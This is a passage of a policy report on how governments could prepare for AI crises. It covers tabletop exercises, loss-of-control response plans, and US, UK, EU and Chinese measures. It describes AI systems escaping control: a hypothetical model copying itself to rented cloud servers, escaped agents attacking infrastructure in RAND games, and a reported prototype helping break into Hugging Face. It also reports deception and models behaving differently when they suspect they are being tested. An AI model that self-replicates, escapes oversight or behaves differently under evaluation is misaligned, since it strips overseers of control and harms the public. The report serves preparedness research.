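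Raters also thought a government would need to prepare nearly all of the 13 capabilities in advance. It could improvise more in biological and cyber crises, where it could use existing health and security agencies, than after a loss of control or a seizure of power.

Mengesha and colleagues found none of the capabilities on their list indispensable in one scenario, "Winning the AGI Race". They suggest that the list may have missed something, or that emergency response may be the wrong tool for that problem.

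The pilot is too small to base a budget on. At most two people rated each capability, and they came from the team that designed the exercise. Rating all 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments, each with several parts, even with only one rater. The method also doesn't account for what each capability would cost or which ones a country already has.

The figure of 12 out of 13 is especially uncertain because raters had to judge whether anything else would work in events that have never happened. The high ranking for coordination is easier to believe because it fits past crises. The paper cites research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, governments built the networks they needed only once the crisis was under way.

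### A worked example: a model copies itself to rented computers

Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking what the government would do if an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers today. Suppose it happens at an American company on a Friday night.

The government would probably hear of an AI crisis from someone else. The developer might notice a large transfer of data, the cloud company might notice a strange customer, or a victim might notice that the model had broken into its systems. In July, Hugging Face was already containing the break-in when its staff made contact with OpenAI's.

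The law may not make anyone report quickly enough. California has required developers to report serious safety incidents since January 2026, but gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Suppose a model is copying itself, and each copy can rent servers for another copy every 12 hours. There would be four copies after one day and 64 after three. The model would run out of money or available chips long before the fifteenth day, but by then officials would be searching for many copies in several countries.

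*Which agency is in charge?* CISA helps protect civilian networks, the FBI investigates computer crime, and CAISI knows how to test models. Intelligence agencies would want to know whether a foreign government had stolen the model and made the theft look like an escape. If nobody had decided beforehand who should lead, these agencies could spend the weekend working it out. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis now, which would cost almost nothing.

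The lead agency must be able to get the developer's records, tell cloud companies what to look for, and have them suspend the right accounts without destroying evidence. Most companies would probably help voluntarily, but the agency needs legal authority to compel any that refuse or are afraid of being sued. If the computers are abroad, it also needs an ally's help.

*How fast must it act?* The table gives some illustrative targets.

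| Time since discovery | What should have happened | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The developer has told a government duty officer | Nobody knows whom to call, or lawyers advise waiting |
| 3 hours | The lead agency has confirmed the escape and warned cloud companies | No technical staff are on call |
| 12 hours | Cloud companies have suspended the accounts and saved the evidence | A company doubts that the order is lawful |
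| 24 hours | Allies have done the same in their countries | Officials have no contacts there, or no secure way to reach them |
| 1 week | Independent experts have looked for remaining copies | The government has to rely on the developer's word |

Under a test from Mengesha and colleagues, a government can use a capability only once the need for it exists, the government knows enough to agree to use it, and the action can reach its target. In this example, the need exists from Friday night, but the government knows nothing until somebody reports the escape. If the report takes 72 hours and the order takes six, halving the reporting time saves 36 hours, compared with three hours from halving the time for the order.

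### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has run many games to see how officials might handle such crises. In a typical game, 10 to 16 people play the president's senior security advisers for two hours. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend. In the second half the crisis changes, usually for the worse. Rich Girven of RAND says the goal is preparedness, not prediction. The table describes six sets of games. RAND's European branch ran the last set with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute.

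| Scenario | Crisis | Games and players |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and escaped AI agents turn out to be responsible | Four games over two months from spring 2025, with 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts |
| Two Moonshots | China begins a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, then an American company says it has done so | Six games, published in October 2025 |
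| Viral Uplift | A virus made with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic | Ten games, published in April 2026, with 119 officials, analysts and specialists |
| Societal Warfare | China exploits Americans' anger about AI, then physically attacks AI infrastructure | Seven games from June 2025 to April 2026, with players including former officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers |
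| Economic disruption (two scenarios) | AI replaces workers and upsets the economy | 26 games from April 2025 to May 2026, with players including former officials, business leaders and policy experts |
| FlowGPT | Criminals exploit a state-backed AI model, then an equally capable open-weight model appears | Three games, published in July 2026, each with 15 to 20 senior officials, in Germany, the Netherlands and France |

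RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games, and its *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17. Some games may appear in more than one RAND report, so these numbers can't be added to get a total.

In the Robot Insurgency games, players often could not choose a response until they knew who was responsible. Some wanted to prepare for war over Taiwan if China had launched the attack, but if AI agents had launched it by themselves, players wanted China's help to shut down networks quickly. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the United States could hardly do both. Players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres the attackers might have entered and strengthening the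 defences of power and water systems.

After the first attack, players wanted to shut down selected machines, but did not know which were vulnerable or whether the government could shut them down. When the AI agents began taking over factories in the second half, one group realised that the agents had probably compromised the phone and computer networks it would need to coordinate a response. Players in two games also disagreed about what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

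Finding the culprit was also slow in the Societal Warfare games, where protest, foreign propaganda and sabotage were hard to tell apart. State and local officials might have to respond first, without clear information from Washington, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*.

Governments in the games also depended on companies' own accounts of their models. In Two Moonshots, players had to decide whether the American company had built AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players who thought being first would give a country a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. The disagreement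 about whether to race or slow down reappeared during the crisis, when there was little time to settle it.

The European officials' fictional government had funded the company whose model criminals were exploiting, so acting against the company meant admitting the government's own mistake. According to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), the officials had also not agreed beforehand when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. An agreed trigger would have shortened that debate.

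Players in other games wanted tools that would be useful even without AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that those facing the pandemic gave the highest priority to better disease surveillance and early warning. After the economic games, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* recommended that governments monitor the labour market in real time and authorise emergency payments in advance.

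### What games can and cannot prove

Games give no evidence about how likely a crisis is. AI agents were to blame in all four Robot Insurgency games because RAND wrote the scenario that way. Players asked for better ways to identify an attacker partly because the scenario withheld the attacker's identity, and nobody measured whether having them would have improved the players' decisions.

The results also depend on who played. Analysts outnumbered current and former officials by about two to one in the Robot Insurgency games, and one game had a single official and 11 analysts. RAND's note-takers recorded both the capabilities players asked for and those the discussion seemed to imply, so the records may partly reflect the note-takers' own interpretation.

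Running more games does not remove these problems. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years and concludes that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe. That may be true, but how dangerous a race becomes in a game depends partly on the designers' rules.

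A game can still reveal a gap in preparations. If the officials who would handle a real escape cannot say who is in charge, the government has a problem even if the scenario is unlikely. Success in a game is weaker evidence that the government is prepared, because the players knew when the crisis would start and were already in the same room.

RAND plans to repeat scenarios and give players some of the capabilities that earlier groups wanted. It could make this a real experiment by randomly assigning similar groups to play with or without a capability, then comparing how quickly and how well they decide. Organisers would have to define success beforehand. In Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, the security researcher Brian Donohue says companies' security exercises can turn into "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" without a clear aim.

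### Published plans for a loss of control

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), one of the earliest studies of the US government's readiness for an AI emergency, included loss of control among its three scenarios. Researchers have since published several response plans, but the plans define loss of control differently, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, written for the AI safety group Apollo Research.

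A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control so broadly that an AI system disobeying its operator's instructions could qualify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI's July incident would probably meet the bill's definition but not the report's. An agency might receive thousands of trivial reports if it used the broad definition, but with the narrow one it might hear nothing until it was too late.

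To deal with this, Stix and colleagues grade incidents by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does too little damage to count as a national emergency. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, though doing so may take a lot of resources. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. On this scale, the July incident was a deviation.

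The table compares their plan with *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026).

| Stage | Somani and colleagues | Stix and colleagues | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Shared warning signs, better tests and tracking of computing power | Close monitoring by people and AI | Left for other researchers |
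| Escalation | Incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and regular drills | Three degrees of severity, and emergency plans that are easy to start | Three classes of response, with senior approval for the most drastic |
| Containment | Fast, flexible measures that developers prepare in advance | Limits on what each AI system can reach and do, set before anyone uses it | Automatic cut-offs for accidents, and step-by-step measures against a hostile AI |
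| Recovery | Not a separate stage | Not a separate stage | Make sure the AI is gone before restoring systems |

A government must be able to detect a loss of control over AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including deception, manipulation of people and secret efforts to escape oversight. Such signs may appear in tests before an AI does any damage. But Somani and colleagues caution that models may behave differently in tests than in use, and that anyone can alter an open-weight model without the developer's knowledge. Governments therefore also need reports from cloud companies and victims.

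Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes by severity. In the mildest, officials or developers act within a single data centre. The second restricts important infrastructure, for example by shutting down part of a cloud network. The third shuts down power or other essential systems over a wide area. This could kill many people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for an imminent threat to humanity's control of its future.

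Gruetzemacher suggests moving to a more drastic class of response when the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage the response would do. Officials who waited for that point could act too late. Suppose that shutting down part of a cloud network would cost $10 billion, and that an escaped model has caused $1 billion of damage, a total that doubles every day. The damage would not pass $10 billion until the fourth day, when the model might have spread elsewhere. Officials should instead compare the cost of acting with the harm that acting would prevent. If there were a one-in-five chance that the model would cause a further $100 billion of damage, a shutdown sure to stop it would prevent $20 billion of damage on average. That is twice the cost of the shutdown, so it would be worth ordering at once.

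*Containment.* For accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those stock exchanges use to halt trading when prices fall too quickly. These breakers are cheap to prepare and quick to reset. Against an AI that is actively resisting control, Gruetzemacher recommends that officials take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in force until they are sure it has worked.

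It is hard to know which kind of incident has occurred. Experts were still arguing about the Hugging Face break-in weeks later. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the plan does not explain how to tell the difference. Officials would need first steps that suit both cases, such as isolating the affected computers and preserving evidence.

*Recovery.* If officials reconnect the computers before removing every copy of the AI, the crisis could restart, but a longer shutdown would cause more suffering. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to secure supplies of food, medicine and backup power in advance, partly so that fear of the consequences does not keep leaders from ordering a necessary shutdown. Those supplies would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack. Securing them is the most useful part of the plan because it does not depend on predicting how an AI will behave.

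### A preparedness checklist

Agencies and companies have already held some rehearsals. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes the federal government's first exercise on AI security incidents, for which CISA brought together more than 50 experts in June 2024. In May 2026 officials from six federal agencies joined AI company leaders at a retreat, held by Sunnylands and RAND, that included a simulated cyber crisis (Sunnylands, 2026). AI companies also rehearse privately for a runaway AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. But if companies and agencies practise separately, neither will find out whether they can work together.

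A permanent response team would be cheap. Keeping one desk staffed day and night takes about five people, so ten desks would need 50. At $300,000 each, they would cost $15 million a year, or about an eight-thousandth of the cost of a Manhattan Project. Persuading skilled people to leave AI companies and getting agencies to accept one leader would be harder than funding the team.

The checklist below gives each ability a test that it could fail.

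| Ability | What should exist before a crisis | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Rapid reports from developers and cloud companies, and government staff who can check them | A developer reports a mock escape at a weekend, and assessors time how long the lead agency takes to confirm the facts |
| Authority | One lead agency for each type of crisis, and clear legal powers | Government lawyers draft a shutdown order within an hour, and a retired judge looks for flaws |
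| Plans | First steps that work when nobody knows the cause, and a list of systems to disconnect or protect | Teams respond to a mock attack without learning who is behind it |
| People | Specialists in AI, cybersecurity and disease, on call and with security clearance | The agency calls them without warning and counts how many are working within two hours |
| Secure communications | A way to reach companies, states and allies if ordinary networks fail | Officials run an exercise without their usual phones, email or internet |
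| Allied contacts | Named counterparts abroad, and a channel to China for AI incidents | An ally suspends a mock account on a cloud computer in its own country |
| Rehearsal | Regular exercises that include the companies and the officials who would really be in charge | Outside assessors check whether agencies have fixed the faults from the previous exercise |

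## What governments have done so far

In early December 2026, the United States had most of the leading AI companies but no federal law on the safety of their models. The binding rules for frontier developers came from a few American states, the European Union and China. The table lists the main federal steps.

| Step | Status | Date | Legal force | Money | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
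| Government testing before release | In force | 2 June 2026 | Binds agencies, voluntary for companies | None of its own | Agencies tested some models and published no results |
| "Super Intelligence" order | In force | 29 September 2026 | Binds agencies | None | Agencies changed their wording |
| White House accord | Promised | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Companies pay | Companies agreed deadlines, the first on 31 December |
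| Super Intelligence Force | In force | Early October 2026 | Advisory | Not stated | Report due around the start of February 2027 |
| Pentagon committee on future AI | In force | Law of December 2025 | Required by law | Not stated | Report due by 31 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Proposed | Before Congress in December 2026 | None yet | Not applicable | None |

### American testing before release

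The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

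Agencies finished the testing framework by early August, but the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. OpenAI says it submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but the public cannot tell what the testers looked for or whether Astra did well.

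The tests also cover only part of the danger. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses might never qualify as a covered frontier model. A review before release also does little about accidents inside a company, such as the one that led to the July break-in at Hugging Face.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), helps run the reviews. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The Institute for Progress recommended at least $84 million. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre has stopped publishing its findings, and members of Congress began asking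 why in August.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, the centre's parent. Critics fear that political staff will soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope the centre will gain influence and money. Publishing the centre's results would help settle this, because outsiders could see whether the findings had changed.

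The centre has had some success in planning for incidents. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that these include watching for unexpected activity, telling the government, and confirming that an incident is contained before restarting agents. Such steps would have been useful in July.

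### The accord and the new name

The order of 29 September changed little beyond the government's vocabulary. It places no duties on companies and has no penalties, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. It gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence". If Congress adopted a definition broader or narrower than the present one for AI, existing laws could cover different products.

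The accord signed the same day is more substantial. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI promised four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The technical safeguards are meant to include ones that stop models from breaking into other people's systems. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

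At first the accord had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with officials on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, describes:

- *By 31 December 2026:* Each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for its technical controls.
- *By 31 January 2027:* Each company has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

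The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore keep its December promise by hiring an undemanding auditor and giving it little to examine.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it may also have some indirect legal force. Arnold & Porter points out that regulators could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, or as misleading to investors if the company has sold shares to the public. Customers might write the four layers into their contracts, and courts might come to see them as the normal standard of care. This would work better for a precise promise, such as "Hire an auditor by 31 December", than for a promise to control a model that can hack, because nobody has defined a minimum standard for that.

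### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in early October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The vice chairs include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members.

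The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and can take longer if needed. Under its charter, it is to examine how companies and agencies report hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that industry would remain mainly responsible for managing the risks.

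A report limited to existing powers could still, for example, name a lead agency to handle an escaped model or set up a duty desk that companies can call at any hour, but only Congress can pass safeguards on emergency orders. Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* reports that the task force will also consider what responsibility the federal government should have for AI, so its recommendations may go beyond existing powers.

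The Force has already tried to manage alarm over encryption. After AI companies made discoveries that could weaken current encryption, the NSA called for "immediate" upgrades. At the meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies repeated the government's view that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Both statements can be true, because replacing encryption across the economy takes years. But a bank that read both in the same week might still be unsure how quickly to act.

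Two other bodies have narrower jobs. The Justice Department announced a task force on 5 November to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). The defence law that Trump signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must study how AGI might develop, what rival countries are doing and how people could keep the ability to override such systems. The law does not require other departments to plan for AGI.

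### Three bills in Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three most serious federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would demand:

- *The FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves the regulator the most freedom.
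- *The MONITOR Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- *The SAFE AI Act*, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models do to third parties without being told to. The government could also require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow.

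Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. The testing is officially voluntary, but since the Anthropic order, companies may not feel free to refuse. A licensing law would at least give them published standards and a way to appeal.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei proposed, but most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028, only months before late 2028, the median date for superintelligence that Jaffe and Sherburn got from the AI Futures Model. A bill based on such short timelines would need to have its incident reporting and evaluators in place much sooner.

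Democrats will control Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. If Trump vetoed a bill, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, assuming every member voted.

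That much Republican support is conceivable, since some Republicans already back rules for frontier developers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But worry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills does not necessarily lead to votes for testing models. Congress is also slow. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts a difficult fight, partly because Trump resists anything that might hold the industry back. Democrats have not agreed whether to create a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee leaders oppose it because it would take work away from them.

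Some states have gone further. Tam's *United States* reports that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. These laws impose the main binding safety duties on frontier developers in the United States. They give state officials information that the federal government may lack, but a state cannot run an intelligence agency or negotiate with China.

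### Britain

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the Associated Press puts its budget at about $80 million a year. The institute has no legal right to examine models, so it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time the company had left it out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

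Part of the reason was that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test new models before the British saw them, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports, citing Politico. A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Fixing American systems before sharing a model that can break into them makes some sense, but the delay leaves British hospitals and banks exposed to flaws that American officials already know about.

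Britain still has some access. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and later an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In its December paper, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the institute found that in 96% of cases Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, so even well-funded testers with full access could miss a danger.

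On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. His office also set out plans for a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The compact has no signatories yet, and Britain will seek support for it during its 2027 presidency of the G20. Burnham has indicated that the compact should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September.

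Britain's planning for AI is more general. In 2023 the Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030, from disappointing progress to powerful systems that behave unpredictably. The National Capabilities Assessment covers how well the country could respond to emergencies of all kinds. Capability-based planning could start from scenarios like these, and the government could use the assessment to check whether the country has each capability it needs.

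In an emergency, ministers could also use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which was not written with AI in mind but lets them make temporary regulations to prevent serious harm. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. These limits come close to the safeguards that American emergency law lacks.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules.

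Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from AI companies, test their models, and order them to restrict a model or take it off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are stronger than any the US federal government has over AI safety.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Those that follow it have five days to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself out of their control. A five-day deadline is far too slow for a model whose copies double every 12 hours.

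The Act also excludes research and testing on models before they reach the market, so it might not have covered the OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face. Defence and national security are also excluded, and most emergency powers belong to the 27 member countries. If an escaped model were running in Ireland, Germany and Poland, the Commission could question its developer, but national authorities would have to find and disconnect the computers.

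RAND researchers in Europe have called for an AGI Preparedness Report because Europe has no common plan for AGI. They worry that Europe has too little computing power and investment to influence how AGI develops, and that its institutions have not worked out what they would do if AGI arrived soon. Little would be lost by producing the report if AGI did not arrive soon, but it would have no legal force.

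### China

In February 2025 China revised its National Emergency Response Plan and included AI security among the risks that officials should monitor. The plan tells every level of government how to handle emergencies, so listing AI security there makes somebody responsible for it. In September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee published a non-binding technical guide for companies that offer generative AI. The guide grades incidents by severity and explains how to prepare for them, respond and recover.

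Other Chinese rules are binding. Since 2023, companies have had to register many public AI services and pass a security assessment before launch. Since November 2025, most companies that run computer networks have had to report a serious cybersecurity incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. California, by comparison, usually allows 15 days to report an AI safety incident.

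China may be less prepared than its short deadlines suggest. Its assessments of AI services have dealt largely with forbidden content, including political content, and a model that avoids banned topics can still be very good at hacking. The emergency guide is for services that people already use, so it is less suited to an unreleased model escaping from a developer. A legal duty to report also helps only if people obey it, and local officials may hide bad news from their superiors, as they did early in the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan.

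### International agreements

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

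The alerts could still be useful, because a warning from one company might let others check their own models the same day. But nobody can rely on the alerts until the signatories agree on which incidents to report and whom to call.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked on 23 November for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The request is not binding, and the American government had already objected two months earlier, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that governments should avoid creating international structures that might constrain innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*. Other countries could still agree on a framework, but without the United States it would have little power over most of the leading developers.

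### How the four compare

The next table compares the four governments on five of the abilities in the preparedness checklist.

| Ability | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Early access to most leading models, but voluntary and secret; some states require incident reports | Skilled testers with voluntary access | Compulsory risk assessments and incident reports, with gaps for research | Registration before launch; reports of serious cyber incidents within hours |
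| Authority | Wide emergency and export powers, with doubts about how they apply to AI | General emergency law, but no AI law | Can restrict or withdraw models on the market | Broad powers over companies, with few legal limits |
| Plans | Voluntary incident practices; Force's report still to come | Scenarios and a new Cabinet committee | Rules for companies, but no AGI plan | AI in the national emergency plan, with a technical guide |
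| People | A small testing centre without a permanent head, plus the intelligence agencies | A testing institute with about eight times the American centre's budget | An AI Office that also has many other duties | State research institutes and cybersecurity agencies |
| Rehearsal | A CISA exercise in 2024 and a simulated cyber crisis in 2026 | The AI Security Institute helped RAND run games abroad | Officials from three member countries played those games | Little public evidence |

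These entries mostly describe what exists on paper. No government has published results from the kind of test listed in the checklist, such as timing how long it takes to suspend a mock account at a foreign cloud company. American officials have the advantage of being close to the companies and can get their models first. Britain's testers have more money but depend on decisions made in California and Washington. The EU has the clearest legal powers over products, and China has the fastest reporting rules, but neither is home to most of the leading developers.

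The four governments could also address weaknesses in their current measures with modest changes. American officials could publish a summary of each test without revealing how to misuse the model. Britain could give its institute a legal right of access to models sold there. The EU could extend emergency reporting to models that companies use only internally, and China could let foreign experts see how it handles an AI incident. The governments could take these steps without agreeing on how near AGI is.

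### How far these steps are from mobilisation

| Government | Public spending | Legal compulsion | Central direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Low: $10 million a year for the testing centre | Low: mostly voluntary, apart from the June export order | Low: the Force coordinates, but companies manage the risks |
| United Kingdom | Low: about $80 million a year for the institute, plus cyber defence | Low: access to models is voluntary | Low: the Cabinet committee is new |
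| European Union | Low: the AI Office's budget is small | Low: ordinary regulation of products | Low: members keep most emergency powers |
| China | Low: a state fund worth about $7 billion a year, mostly for industry | Low or medium: compulsory registration and strong informal pressure | Medium: the state sets goals and companies compete |

All four are far from a war economy. The American testing centre costs about one twelve-thousandth as much per year as a modern Manhattan Project. The Genesis Mission's $5 billion, also reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026), is 500 times the centre's annual budget.

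The June export order came closest to wartime compulsion, but it applied to one company and lasted 18 days. The American government wants the country to stay ahead, but it has not told companies what to build or redirected their chips to a national purpose. China directs its companies more, though they also compete for customers and choose many of their own methods.

### The case for acting lightly

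Supporters of the administration think its restraint has been right because heavy rules would slow American companies and do nothing about Chinese ones. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told The Wall Street Journal, arguing that a country in the lead can deal with AI's dangers better than one that has fallen behind. Treasury Secretary Bessent says the people in the laboratories have to accept responsibility.

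Events since July give this argument some support. OpenAI paused training without a government order, and Anthropic postponed its next model. Six large companies have agreed to outside auditors, which Congress would have taken much longer to require. The known damage from escaped agents has been limited. Early laws can also become outdated. Leading models now exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk by so much that its rules may apply to much smaller developers than lawmakers intended.

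But a few months without a disaster are weak evidence that light regulation is safe. If it carried a 5% chance of a disaster each year, a country would still have a more than 97% chance of avoiding one for six months. Companies can also end a voluntary pause whenever a competitor gets ahead.

The defence justifies the absence of a licensing system better than it justifies the neglect of the testing centre. Licensing could delay useful products, but giving the centre a permanent director and a larger budget would not. Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a normal technology, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. A government that leaves safety to companies especially needs such tests, because without them it has only the companies' word that self-policing works.
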